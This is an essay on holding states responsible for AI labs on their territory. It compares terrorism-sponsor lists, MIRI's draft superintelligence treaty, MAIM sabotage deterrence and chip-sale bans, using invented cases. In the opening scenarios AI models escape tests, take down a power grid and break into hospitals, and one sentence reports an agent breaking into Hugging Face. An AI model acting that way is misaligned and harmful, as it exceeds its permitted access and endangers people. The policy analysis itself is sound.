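Norland licenses its lab, keeps inspectors on site and requires the lab to report accidents within a day. Even so, a model escapes during a test and shuts down a neighboring country's power grid, killing 200 people. Norland halts the test within the hour and calls the neighbor.

Estmark, a hypothetical state, does not interfere with its AI lab. A neighboring state's cybersecurity agency sends records to Estmark's government showing that the lab's AI agents have twice entered hospital networks during tests, and asks it to suspend the tests until the lab has fixed the problem. The lab is Estmark's largest taxpayer, and the government does not reply. A month later the agents disable three hospitals, and 40 patients die.

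An AI lab loses its license at home for concealing accidents. Sorvia, which has no labs of its own, offers it cheap power, a ten-year tax exemption and a promise of no inspections. The lab moves there, and so far nothing has gone wrong.

| Condition | Norland supervises | Estmark ignores a warning | Sorvia invites a banned lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave wrong | Yes, by accident | Yes, by accident after a warning | None yet |
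| Knowledge | Of the general risk | Of this specific fault | Of the lab's record |
| Capacity | Used | Unused | Given away by promise |
| Refusal | No | Yes, by silence | Only if someone asks |
| Fair response | Help with repairs, perhaps compensation | Compensation and trade penalties | Demands for inspection, limits on chips and sales |

Norland had the most deaths but deserves the least blame. It knew more about its lab than the other two governments did about theirs because it had sent inspectors. A rule that punished hosts for what they knew, without crediting what they did, would discourage governments from sending inspectors. Norland might still owe compensation for the damage, though not as a punishment, since its neighbor's people bore a risk from which Norland profited.

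Estmark meets all four premises. The neighbor identified the fault, asked for something Estmark could have done in an afternoon, and got no answer. The neighbor would also find it easier to prove causation than Bosnia did after Srebrenica, because suspending the tests would very probably have saved the patients. But Estmark's ministers did not want anyone to die, and bombing their capital would be a wildly disproportionate response to negligence. The neighbor could suspend trade agreements, exclude the lab from its market and claim damages. If Estmark kept ignoring warnings while people died, the argument for harsher measures would grow stronger each time, because a government that knows its inaction leads to deaths is closer to choosing them.

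Sorvia fits the ordinary meaning of "harbor" best, because it took in an organization that was escaping another country's law and promised to protect it. A ban in one country does not bind another, and if the first country had banned the lab to protect a local competitor, Sorvia would have done nothing worse than attract a business. But the lab lost its license for hiding accidents, which any host should want to investigate, and Sorvia gave up its power to investigate as part of the deal. Other governments would be justified in asking for inspections and in withholding chips until Sorvia agreed. If the lab later caused a disaster, Sorvia could not use its lack of knowledge or capacity as an excuse, because it gave up both in the deal.

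## Official lists of offending states as a model for AI

The trade penalties and chip limits that might suit Estmark and Sorvia resemble the existing practice of designation, in which a government formally lists another state as an offender and attaches legal penalties to the listing. The best-known example is the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, which dates from 1979. It treats a host's conduct as grounds for economic penalties, which makes it a more realistic model for AI than the invasion of Afghanistan.

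### How the terrorism list works

Three American laws let the secretary of state designate a government that has "repeatedly provided support for acts of international terrorism", according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Sponsors of Acts of International Terrorism* (2021). One covers foreign aid, another arms, and the third exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. None defines international terrorism, so the secretary has a lot of discretion.

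In 2004, following the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, Congress added harboring to the test. Repeated support now included letting terrorists use a country's territory as a sanctuary, if the government "expressly consents to, or with knowledge, allows, tolerates, or disregards such use". This rule was more careful than Bush's, because it required the government to know about the use and led only to economic penalties. In 2018, Congress repealed the export law that contained the rule, but the law that requires annual reports on terrorism still defines sanctuary in much the same way.

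The arms law also covers governments that willfully help a group obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government that knowingly gave terrorists an AI model for designing a disease could arguably qualify under that clause today.

The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the penalties in a post about Cuba. The United States bans arms exports and most aid to a listed state, and requires licenses to export goods that could strengthen its military or help it support terrorism. American officials must oppose World Bank loans to it, and Americans need a license for financial dealings with its government. A listed state also loses part of its immunity in American courts, so Americans can sue it over deaths and injuries from terrorism it supported. The president can waive many of the restrictions case by case.

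A government can get off the list in two ways. If a government's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, the president can certify that it does not support terrorism and has promised not to in the future. A government that has not changed its leaders must make the same promise and have gone six months without supporting terrorism, and the president must give Congress 45 days' notice. During that time, Congress can pass a resolution blocking the removal.

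### Who is on the list, and why governments leave it

In December 2026, Cuba, Iran and North Korea were the three countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. The list has changed three times since the start of 2020. Sudan was removed on 14 December 2020, Cuba was put back on 12 January 2021, and Syria was removed on 24 August 2026 after 47 years (Watkins 2026, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor designation after 47 years*).

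Syria came off the list because it had a new government, under the former rebel leader Ahmed al-Sharaa. Rubio (2026), in *Rescission of Syria's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*, credited al-Sharaa's government with joining the coalition against Islamic State and disrupting the networks of al Qaeda and Hezbollah. Rubio also lifted a terrorist designation from Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the group al-Sharaa had led. He said the two steps removed the last major barriers to private investment in Syria, which suggests that the listing had deterred companies as well as directly restricting trade. According to the law firm Steptoe, some export rules still had to be rewritten.

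The eight removals since 1979 give a rough idea of what gets a state off the list.

| Government | Years on the list | What preceded its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1979–1982 | The United States wanted to help it in its war with Iran |
| South Yemen | 1979–1990 | It merged with North Yemen |
| Iraq | 1990–2004 | An American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein |
| Libya | 1979–2006 | Qaddafi gave up terrorism and his weapons programs |
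| North Korea | 1988–2008, relisted in 2017 | Talks on its nuclear program |
| Cuba | 1982–2015, relisted in 2021 | President Obama announced that he would restore diplomatic relations |
| Sudan | 1993–2020 | The army overthrew its ruler, and the new government settled American claims |
| Syria | 1979–2026 | Rebels overthrew Assad |

Libya is the clearest case of a state that was removed from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism after its ruler gave up terrorism. But it had been on the list for nine years when the Lockerbie bomb exploded, and it changed course only after the Security Council also imposed sanctions. Writing about Iran, the American public broadcaster WGBH (2015) noted that a listing usually has an impact only when strong multilateral sanctions back it. Removal from the list doesn't prove that a state has stopped sponsoring terrorism. Experts say Iraq kept sponsoring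 terrorism after the United States removed it in 1982, according to the political science blog Duck of Minerva.

Removals from the list are an imperfect measure of success, because a government may reduce its support for terrorism and stay listed. The list's effect is also hard to isolate, since listed states usually face other sanctions. Baker McKenzie notes that the United States' relisting of Cuba in 2021 had limited practical consequences because Cuba was already under a comprehensive embargo. Little in the record suggests that listing alone changes a determined sponsor's policy.

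### Sudan, Cuba and the states never listed

The list has worked better as a bargaining tool. Sudan expelled bin Laden in 1996, and the State Department later called it "a generally cooperative counterterrorism partner" while keeping it on the list, as WGBH reported. In November 2018 the Trump administration said it would consider removing Sudan if the country met conditions that included respect for human rights and religious freedom. In April 2019 the army overthrew Sudan's ruler, Omar al-Bashir. In October 2020 Trump announced that Sudan would come off the list once it paid $335 million to American victims of terrorism and their families. Within days, Sudan also agreed to normalize relations with Israel.

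The listing helped the victims by letting them sue Sudan, but it was much less useful as an incentive to stop supporting terrorists. Sudan stayed on the list for years after it began cooperating, and then had to meet demands unrelated to its current conduct toward terrorists. Another government thinking of giving up an armed group could reasonably conclude that doing so would not be enough to get it off the list.

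Cuba's case is worse for the list's credibility, because successive administrations reached opposite conclusions about much the same conduct. The Obama administration removed Cuba in 2015 after a review found that it met the legal test for removal. Trump's secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, put it back nine days before Trump left office in 2021. In *U.S. Announces Designation of Cuba as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*, Pompeo (2021) accused Cuba of "granting safe harbor to terrorists". One of the grounds was that Cuba had refused Colombia's request to extradite ten leaders of the National Liberation Army (ELN), a Colombian guerrilla group. Cuba cited the protocols of peace negotiations to justify its refusal, according to the State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2023*. The Intercept (2023) reported that a later Colombian president, Gustavo Petro, said Cuba's listing needed to be corrected.

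President Joe Biden tried to remove Cuba from the list six days before his term ended. Biden (2025), in *Certification of Rescission of Cuba's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*, told Congress that Cuba had given terrorism no support in the previous six months. Fortune (2025) reported that Cuba announced at the same time that it would release 553 prisoners, though it did not link the two decisions. Trump cancelled the removal on his first day back, before the 45-day notice period ended. Rubio (2025), in *Restoring A Tough U.S.-Cuba Policy*, accused Cuba of providing "food, housing, and medical care to foreign murderers, bombmakers, and hijackers".

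Fugitives live in Cuba, so the charge of harboring has some basis, but Cuba's conduct had hardly changed in those six days. Cuba's foreign minister called the listing "arbitrary" in June 2026, according to Portal Cuba's *Canciller Bruno Rodríguez* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the history makes the complaint hard to dismiss. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned a state-owned Cuban bank, accusing it of serving an Iranian lender (The National's *Marco Rubio accuses Cuba of helping Iran and other 'malign actors'* (2026)).

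Pakistan has never been on the list, although it armed the Taliban in the 1990s and the United States later accused its intelligence agency of supporting attacks on Americans. Unless the president kept issuing waivers, a designation would have barred most of the aid that helped buy Pakistan's cooperation. Because the list has only one level, the United States could not use it to penalize Pakistan for sheltering the Haqqanis while rewarding it for arresting al Qaeda members. Congress's conditions on military reimbursements served that purpose better.

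### Lists for hostage-taking and ransomware

In September 2025 Trump created a second status, "state sponsor of wrongful detention", for governments that jail Americans to gain leverage. The secretary of state can list a government that wrongfully detains an American, fails to release one after being notified, or shows a pattern of such detentions, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening Efforts to Protect U.S. nationals from Wrongful Detention Abroad*. Penalties can include sanctions, export controls and travel restrictions, and releasing the detainees can end the designation (White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025)). Congress then wrote the status into law.

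The wrongful-detention list is better designed than the terrorism list because one of its grounds applies only after a government has been notified and has refused to comply, and because a listed government knows roughly what it must do to be removed. But the first listings also had political motives unrelated to the detentions. The United States listed Iran in February 2026 while pressing it for a nuclear deal and threatening military action (Hansler, *Trump administration designates Iran as a state sponsor of wrongful detention*). On 9 March it added Afghanistan, although it does not recognize the Taliban government (*US Adds Afghanistan To New Blacklist Over Taliban's 'Wrongful Detention' Of Americans*). Both governments were already under heavy American sanctions, so listing them could add little further penalty.

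A 2024 Senate proposal is a closer model for AI, because it concerned private technical groups working in a host country. Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's data and demand money. The Senate Intelligence Committee, led by Mark Warner, put a provision in its annual bill directing the secretary of state and the director of national intelligence to name "state sponsors of ransomware", as CyberScoop reported. Russia was the obvious candidate. A government could qualify by giving gang members a safe haven, and would then face the same kind of treatment as a sponsor of terrorism, according to Computer Weekly's *US lawmakers seek to brand ransomware gangs as terrorists*.

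The bill also named particular gangs. Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organization, objected that these groups constantly change, and told CyberScoop that the names might have worked better as examples. REvil, one of the gangs named, had largely stopped operating in 2022 after Russian police acted against it. This is some evidence that Russia could act against such gangs when it chose to, which makes any claim that it is unable to do so less convincing.

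An AI lab would be easier to identify than a ransomware gang, since it has a name, a payroll and large data centers, but the offence would be harder to define. Ransomware gangs commit extortion, which is a crime almost everywhere, so the drafters could assume the conduct was wrong and concentrate on the states that host the gangs. Training an AI model, however, is legal in the countries where the leading labs work.

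### A draft for AI

A government could be listed for either of two reasons. The first is knowingly allowing unauthorized training, meaning an AI training run that breaks a limit set by law or international agreement. The second is ignoring a specific written warning about a dangerous lab for longer than a fixed period, such as 30 days, or less in an emergency.

The first ground would have no force between states until they agreed on a limit, but governments could adopt the second now. It would cover Estmark, which ignored its neighbor's warning, but not Norland, which supervised its lab. Sorvia would qualify if another government sent it evidence of a particular danger and it refused to investigate, but not merely for taking in a banned lab. The drafters should probably leave out the word "repeatedly", since ignoring even one warning about an AI model could be disastrous.

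Cuba's history suggests separating the job of assessing evidence from the decision to list a state. A standing panel of technical experts could examine the warning, hear the host's reply and publish its findings. It could use records of chip purchases and electricity consumption to detect a large training run, but it could not see from outside what happens during a test. Even OpenAI took days to realize that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. The panel would therefore need inspectors, or at least access to the lab's logs. A host might refuse such access to protect trade secrets, so refusal should count against it only if it also rejects reasonable safeguards, such as inspectors from neutral countries.

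A single foreign minister could decide quickly but would be open to the same political pressures as American secretaries of state. A group of participating governments could instead decide by a two-thirds vote, and could not list or remove a country until the panel had reported. This would be slower, but a departing government could no longer change a country's status on its own in its last week in office.

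Penalties could rise in steps, so that participating governments could punish an ally without breaking with it:

1. publication of the findings, with a deadline for the host to respond;
2. limits on exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and on renting computing power abroad;
3. exclusion of the lab's products from participating markets;
4. loss of the host's immunity in participating countries' courts, for harm that followed an ignored warning.

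Chip limits suit this offence because they restrict the activity that caused the complaint. They would have little effect on a model that already exists or on a country that already has plenty of chips in its data centers. The fourth step would give victims a way to seek compensation, which existing law mostly does not provide. It would also invite retaliation, since a listed state could open its own courts to claims against the governments that listed it.

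The conditions for leaving the list should concern only AI. If participating governments added demands about trade or human rights, a host would have less reason to fix the problem, as Sudan's experience suggests. A host could leave the list by stopping the training run or correcting the fault, and then letting the panel in to check. The penalties would lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the members voted to keep them. The conditions would also have to be ones the host could still meet. If a lab had already published a model's weights, for example, the members could ask only for measures against further releases.

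### A list run by the main hosts

The countries most able to run such a list are also the main hosts of frontier labs. The United States has the most experience designating states and great influence over the supply of advanced chips, but its laws for designating state sponsors of terrorism apply only to foreign governments. No American official could have used them against the United States for tolerating the IRA's fundraisers. An American AI list would probably leave out the United States too, just as a Chinese list would leave out China. If each country listed the other, neither would learn much about its own labs.

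The penalties would also be weakest against China and the United States. China already faces American limits on advanced chips, so the threat of more would have less force, much as relisting Cuba added little to the embargo. American companies design most of those chips. Other countries have some leverage, because a Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan manufactures most of the best chips, and the European Union is a large market for AI products. They could run a list together, but Taiwan depends on American protection and European companies depend on American models, so these governments seem unlikely to impose serious penalties on the United States.

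An accusation can be true even if the accuser is self-interested, and a list with gaps could still be useful. The United States and China might both want to stop a lab from moving to a host like Sorvia, if only because neither would control it there. They could agree in advance to deny chips to any country that took in a lab on such terms. That would address the problem that arose when pressure on Sudan sent bin Laden to a worse host. Smaller countries would have good reason to object if the two governments let their own labs do what they punished elsewhere, and the list would still not cover most frontier training.

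## Proposals to hold states answerable for AI training on their territory

The United States and China could cover most frontier training only by accepting limits on their own labs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a full draft of a treaty that would set such limits, with a commentary on every article. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American organization where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published it in November 2025. They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign it, but they specify what a state would owe other states for AI training on its territory, which Bush never did for harboring.

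### A duty to prevent, measured in operations

Under Article I, each party would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone else from building it within its jurisdiction. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a model will be that capable, so the rules instead use the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which inspectors can count.

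Anyone could freely do training runs of up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Above that level, the government would have to report the run in advance to the treaty's technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. The draft bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or above 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of existing models.

These thresholds determine how many chips a person may own without supervision. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> training operations a second in practice. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. The draft lets people keep clusters of up to that size and requires states to move larger clusters into declared, monitored facilities.

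The ban would cover models that have done no great harm, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because training methods improve. By the estimate they cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After five years, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take 243 (3<sup>5</sup>) times fewer, or about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is few enough to train without telling anyone.

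For this reason, Article VIII also restricts research on better training methods and AI chips. It covers work split between countries, as when a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. The article forbids funding, hosting, supervising and teaching prohibited research, and supplying chips for it, so each of the three countries would answer for its own part. Otherwise, each government might claim that the important part happened elsewhere. This is broader than Bush's use of "harbor", which covered only the country where the terrorists were.

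### From a question to an attack

A party that suspected another of breaking the rules would first ask it for an explanation. The other government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. A party could also request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Once the treaty's Executive Council called for one, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving it.

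The Council would initially consist of the United States and China and would approve inspections only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. To make up for this, Scher and colleagues rely partly on the two countries' intelligence services and partly on whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum.

If the Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. Article XII goes much further by allowing any party to take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or private group is working toward superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. These actions include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. The attacker would not need the Council's permission. It also would not have to prove the developer's intent,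 because Article II presumes that unauthorized work above the limits aims at superintelligence.

Force is meant to be a last resort. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first, except in emergencies. The attacker would have to name its targets publicly, state what would make it stop, and stop when that happened. It could not use the action to change the host's government, occupy its territory or take its resources. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Afterward the Council would review whether the action was necessary and proportionate, though the consensus rule suggests that the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, unlike the November draft, would also require the Council to report to a conference of all the parties.

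Scher and colleagues cite Iran and Iraq as precedents and do not mention the harboring doctrine. Their Iranian examples are the UN sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberattack that wrecked uranium centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. Their Iraqi example is the bombing campaign of December 1998, which followed Iraq's obstruction of UN weapons inspectors. The government ran the program in all these cases, so they offer little guidance on a private lab whose government merely failed to stop it.

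Article XII's ban on regime change is its clearest difference from the 2001 response. The Taliban lost control of Afghanistan, whereas a host state under Article XII should lose only a data center. In that respect the article is closer to Clinton's missile strikes and the "unwilling or unable" claim. But Iraq is a worrying example of limited force. The United States bombed it in 1998 and overthrew its government a little over four years later, largely over the same suspected weapons.

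### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that governments would keep such promises. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without good verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect rivals to restrain one another without a treaty.

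Hendrycks and colleagues describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged the nuclear powers from attacking each other. They argue that a state that builds a vastly superior AI might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. Other powers would regard either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no state would make an open bid for superintelligence.

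"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly serious actions a state could take against a rival's AI lab. The state would start by spying on the lab. It might then use hackers or blackmailed employees to corrupt the training data so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, and then physical attacks, though the paper says these would probably be unnecessary. In dire circumstances, a state might threaten assets unrelated to AI. Defense would be difficult, because an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

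This reasoning treats a company's project as its country's project. A rival can act on its own belief that the risk is unacceptable, whether or not the host government directed the lab, knew what it was doing or could have stopped it. MAIM is therefore closer than Article XII to Bush's refusal to distinguish between terrorists and those who harbor them, although its main target is still the project.

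Critics doubt that states could agree on a red line. A missile launch is a distinct event, while AI improves gradually, and a lab might cross the dangerous point without noticing. Scher and colleagues chose to count operations because nobody can predict a model's abilities in advance, and prediction is even harder for a rival looking in from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution. They want states to make the ladder public, separate destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. That would help, but a state would learn from a published ladder mainly what its rival might do, and it also needs to know what would provoke the rival to do it.

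Detection is another weak point. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies is easy, since an undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack may be enough. They are probably right about today's largest projects. They also suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a lab's code and report whether it was complying without revealing its secrets. Smaller projects are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find a data center with 10,000 advanced chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect trouble below 100. A sudden improvement in training methods could make a small project dangerous with little warning. Hendrycks and colleagues also want labs to protect their models better against theft by terrorists, which would make a rival's spying harder too.

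The most serious worry is escalation. China and the United States could hardly treat a missile strike by the other on one of their data centers as a technical dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should prepare cyberattacks so that they never need missiles, and should build data centers far from cities. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a victim might not recognize sabotage. This lowers the risk of retaliation but weakens the deterrent, because a lab that blames a faulty chip will start again. Deterrence would then depend on a general belief that rivals sabotage dangerous projects, and that belief would make governments suspect sabotage behind real accidents.

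### Certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to enforce AI standards. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country's rules and regulators met minimum standards. National regulators would regulate the labs. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling that country specialized chips.

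The certification plan is modeled on the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering. Its best addition is an enforcement rule under which a country could lose its certificate if its laws did not include the import and export bans. Governments often leave sanctions to others because sanctions hurt their own companies. Under this rule, a government that left out the bans to keep trading with an offender would put its own trade at risk.

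The plan also addresses weak hosts. A country without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor companies for it, so it could comply without building a large regulator.

Trager and colleagues exclude AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. Their reasons for starting with civilian AI include that private companies do most frontier development and that military arms control would be slower. But if other countries objected to a private lab, its host government could use this exception by moving the lab's most dangerous project into its defense ministry.

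### A ban on selling chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a narrower penalty. An international agency would monitor how countries regulate frontier AI, and members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that did not comply. Belfield models this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that have not accepted international safeguards.

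Only a few governments would need to take part at first, because the important suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country could not protect itself for long by stockpiling chips, since newer ones would soon make them uncompetitive. The suppliers could resume sales once the country complied.

Belfield has in mind the "compute haven", a country that attracts labs by leaving them unregulated, much as a tax haven attracts money. Sorvia, the invented country that took in a banned lab, is an example. Besides safety, suppliers would have a commercial reason to act, because a haven would undercut their own regulated companies.

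Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and give excluded countries a reason to make their own chips. It could also seem unfair to let only some countries have a technology, and large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Belfield expects the monitoring agency to begin without China, though the agreement would at least show China how to get the existing controls on its chip imports lifted.

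### One unauthorized run

Suppose a private company in Tarland, an invented country, secretly starts training a model on 20,000 H100 chips, which together perform about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. The company plans to use 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total and has told its government that the chips are serving customers.

| Time since the start | Operations completed | Significance |
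|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 10<sup>22</sup> | The MIRI draft requires approval above this level |
| 14 hours | 10<sup>24</sup> | The MIRI draft bans runs above this level |
| 58 days | 10<sup>26</sup> | Belfield's domestic rules apply to runs above this level |
| 116 days | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | The run ends |

On day 20, an employee tells a foreign government about the training, and that government passes the evidence to Tarland. By then, the company has done about 35 times as much training as the MIRI draft allows.

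If Tarland has signed the draft, it may have broken its promise after 14 hours, before it knew of the run. Article I obliges a party to "prevent" such work, which seems to require success, while Article IV obliges it only not to "permit" the run, which suggests that a breach requires some knowledge. In practice inspectors should already be watching a cluster this large, so either the company has fooled them or someone has hidden the chips. Once Tarland discovers the run, it must report it and halt it. If it does so on day 21, it can probably expect closer monitoring and perhaps the loss of some chips. If it has not explained itself by day 25, the United States and China can agree to send inspectors, whom Tarland must admit within a day. If Tarland turns them away, sanctions could follow before the end of the month, and then an attack on the data center. A party that called the situation an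 emergency could attack sooner.

MAIM sets no timetable for a response. A rival might regard the run as routine and ignore it. If it felt threatened, it might begin corrupting the model without telling Tarland, on day 20 or earlier if its own spies had already found the run. The company might blame the resulting faults on its software. If the run continued, the rival could attack the power plant that supplies the data center and perhaps nearby homes. Tarland could remove the rival's motive by halting the run, but only if the rival believed that it had stopped.

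Under certification, Tarland's regulator gets the first chance to act. If it stops the training run and punishes the company, it has met the system's requirements, so Tarland should keep its certificate. If Tarland ignores the warning, it could lose the certificate, though a proper review would probably take months and the run might be over by then. The trade bans would also hurt Tarland's other exporters, including any manufacturer that had used a Tarland company's harmless AI to design its products.

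Belfield's rules would have required the company to notify the government before it started, because the planned total exceeds 10<sup>26</sup>. Tarland should halt the run and might fine the company or the data center, depending on how much each was at fault. If Tarland refused, chip suppliers could stop selling to the country, but the 20,000 chips already there would keep working and the run would finish. Belfield also discusses chips that need regular digital permission to run at full speed, which might let suppliers stop the run within days.

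If the company had planned only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Belfield's threshold would not have required it to notify anyone, but the MIRI draft could have permitted a military attack. The proposals differ because they are based on different views of the danger. Trade and chip bans give a government reasons to prevent the next run, which is enough if a single bad run does limited damage. Scher and colleagues think one run could kill everyone, so they want a penalty that can stop a run already under way.

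### What an agreement adds to the harboring argument

| Design | Wrong | Knowledge | Capacity | Refusal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training above a fixed limit, or banned research | Chip registers and inspectors supply it | Monitored facilities supply much of it | Fixed deadlines, except in emergencies | Sanctions, then force against AI facilities |
| MAIM | Whatever a rival finds threatening | Not required | Not required | Not required | Sabotage, possibly wider attacks |
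| Certification | Rules or enforcement below an agreed standard | National regulators supply it | The organization can help | Not a separate step | Trade bans |
| Chip agreement | Failure to comply with agreed safeguards | Usage reports and audits supply it | Expected of the host | Not a separate step | A reversible ban on chip sales |

An agreement is useful mainly because it defines a wrong, which is otherwise missing from the case against most states that host AI labs. A government that signs the MIRI draft accepts that training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a breach whether or not harm follows. Other governments then need to prove only that the training run took place and how large it was. They don't have to settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe, which experts dispute, although governments must be convinced enough of that risk to sign in the first place.

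The presumption in Article II treats a training run of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations as an attempt at superintelligence, even though the run might produce nothing worse than a slightly better DeepSeek-R1. A breach of this rule is therefore not always grave. The Chemical Weapons Convention also makes it a breach to own nerve gas that nobody has used, but few people object because nerve gas is made to kill. The Article II presumption may be a reasonable basis for stopping the run and inspecting the site, since the company could have asked for permission, but it is a weak basis for bombing a building with people inside.

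The draft also makes it easier to judge what a host state knew and what it was able to do. Each party would give the technical body a register of its large chip clusters and update it every 90 days. A host could hardly claim not to know about a cluster on its own register, or to be unable to reach a building where inspectors already worked. If the chips were missing from the register, the host would have to explain why.

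Even so, the draft would hold a host state responsible for breaking its own promise to prevent the training run, not for the company's act. Grotius treated a ruler who knowingly tolerated a crime in roughly the same way.

### States that never signed

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and Scher and colleagues cannot create an exception for superintelligence by writing one into their text. Their proposal does, however, include several ways to pressure states that do not join.

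Restricting chip sales would be the easiest way to put pressure on non-parties, since the parties would need nobody's consent to stop selling. Under Article VI, officials would by default block sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties. States would need to join to keep large clusters and use them for permitted work. MIRI's *Summary* describes a pact that the United States and China would make first and other countries would join later. Trager and colleagues likewise suggest starting with a small group if a broad agreement isn't possible, and their proposed import bans would affect outsiders through trade.

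Force is much harder to justify. Article XII cites the right of self-defense to allow attacks on facilities in countries that never joined the treaty. The law on using force in self-defense against a threat that has not materialized is unsettled at best. The parties can promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but they cannot make that promise for the country attacked. The United Nations Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

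The precedents do not fill this gap, because neither Iran nor Iraq resembles a country that has accepted no limit on AI. Iran belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Security Council had imposed binding demands on both countries. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor is a closer case. Israel justified the attack as preventing a future nuclear threat, and the Security Council unanimously condemned it.

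States that leave are in a different position because they once agreed to the terms. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions afterward. Scher and colleagues cite in support the sanctions on North Korea, which had left the NPT before it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and North Korea had accepted the Council's authority by joining the United Nations. The sanctions are good evidence that leaving one treaty does not free a state from every obligation, but not that the remaining members may attack it on their own judgment.

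The Security Council could bind states that stay outside an agreement by ordering every state to prevent unauthorized training, as it ordered every state in 2001 to deny terrorists a safe haven. Russia, Britain and France, as well as the United States and China, would have to accept the limit or at least not veto it. Without such an order, a determined state outside the agreement might well allow the training. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite those cases to explain why their proposed rules must be stricter than the NPT's, since they think a single failure could be fatal, but stricter rules also give governments more reason to stay out.

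## Why strong states escaped the doctrine, and what that means for AI

No outside power overthrew the three governments that built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and the United States enforced the harboring doctrine unevenly too. The Taliban government was the only one overthrown under the rule Bush announced in 2001, since he justified the invasion of Iraq mainly on other grounds. Pakistan, which had armed the Taliban and later gave them sanctuary, received about $34 billion from the United States. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States also had links to terrorists that another government could have called harboring or worse, but no one attacked them for it.

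### Saudi Arabia

Fifteen of the 19 hijackers were Saudi. In its final report, the 9/11 Commission called Saudi Arabia "a problematic ally" because its rulers supported American diplomacy against the Taliban while al Qaeda raised money from Saudi individuals and charities. In *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, the Commission's financial investigators Roth, Greenburg and Wille estimated al Qaeda's income at about $30 million a year, much of it from the Gulf. They found no persuasive evidence that any foreign government had financed the group. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Saudi Arabia*, the Commission likewise cleared the Saudi government as an institution but thought that charities with significant government sponsorship might have diverted money to al Qaeda.

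The United States hardly tested whether the Saudis would refuse to act. Roth and colleagues write that before the attacks, American officials asked for help on narrow points, such as access to an al Qaeda financier in Saudi custody, and got mixed results. The officials put Iraq, the Middle East peace process and the oil supply ahead of terrorist fundraising, and did not give the Saudis usable intelligence about it. Inside the United States, the FBI apparently did not focus on Saudi nationals because the kingdom was an "ally", according to a congressional inquiry quoted in Mother Jones' *Read The 28 Declassified Pages About Potential Saudi Involvement In 9/11* (2016).

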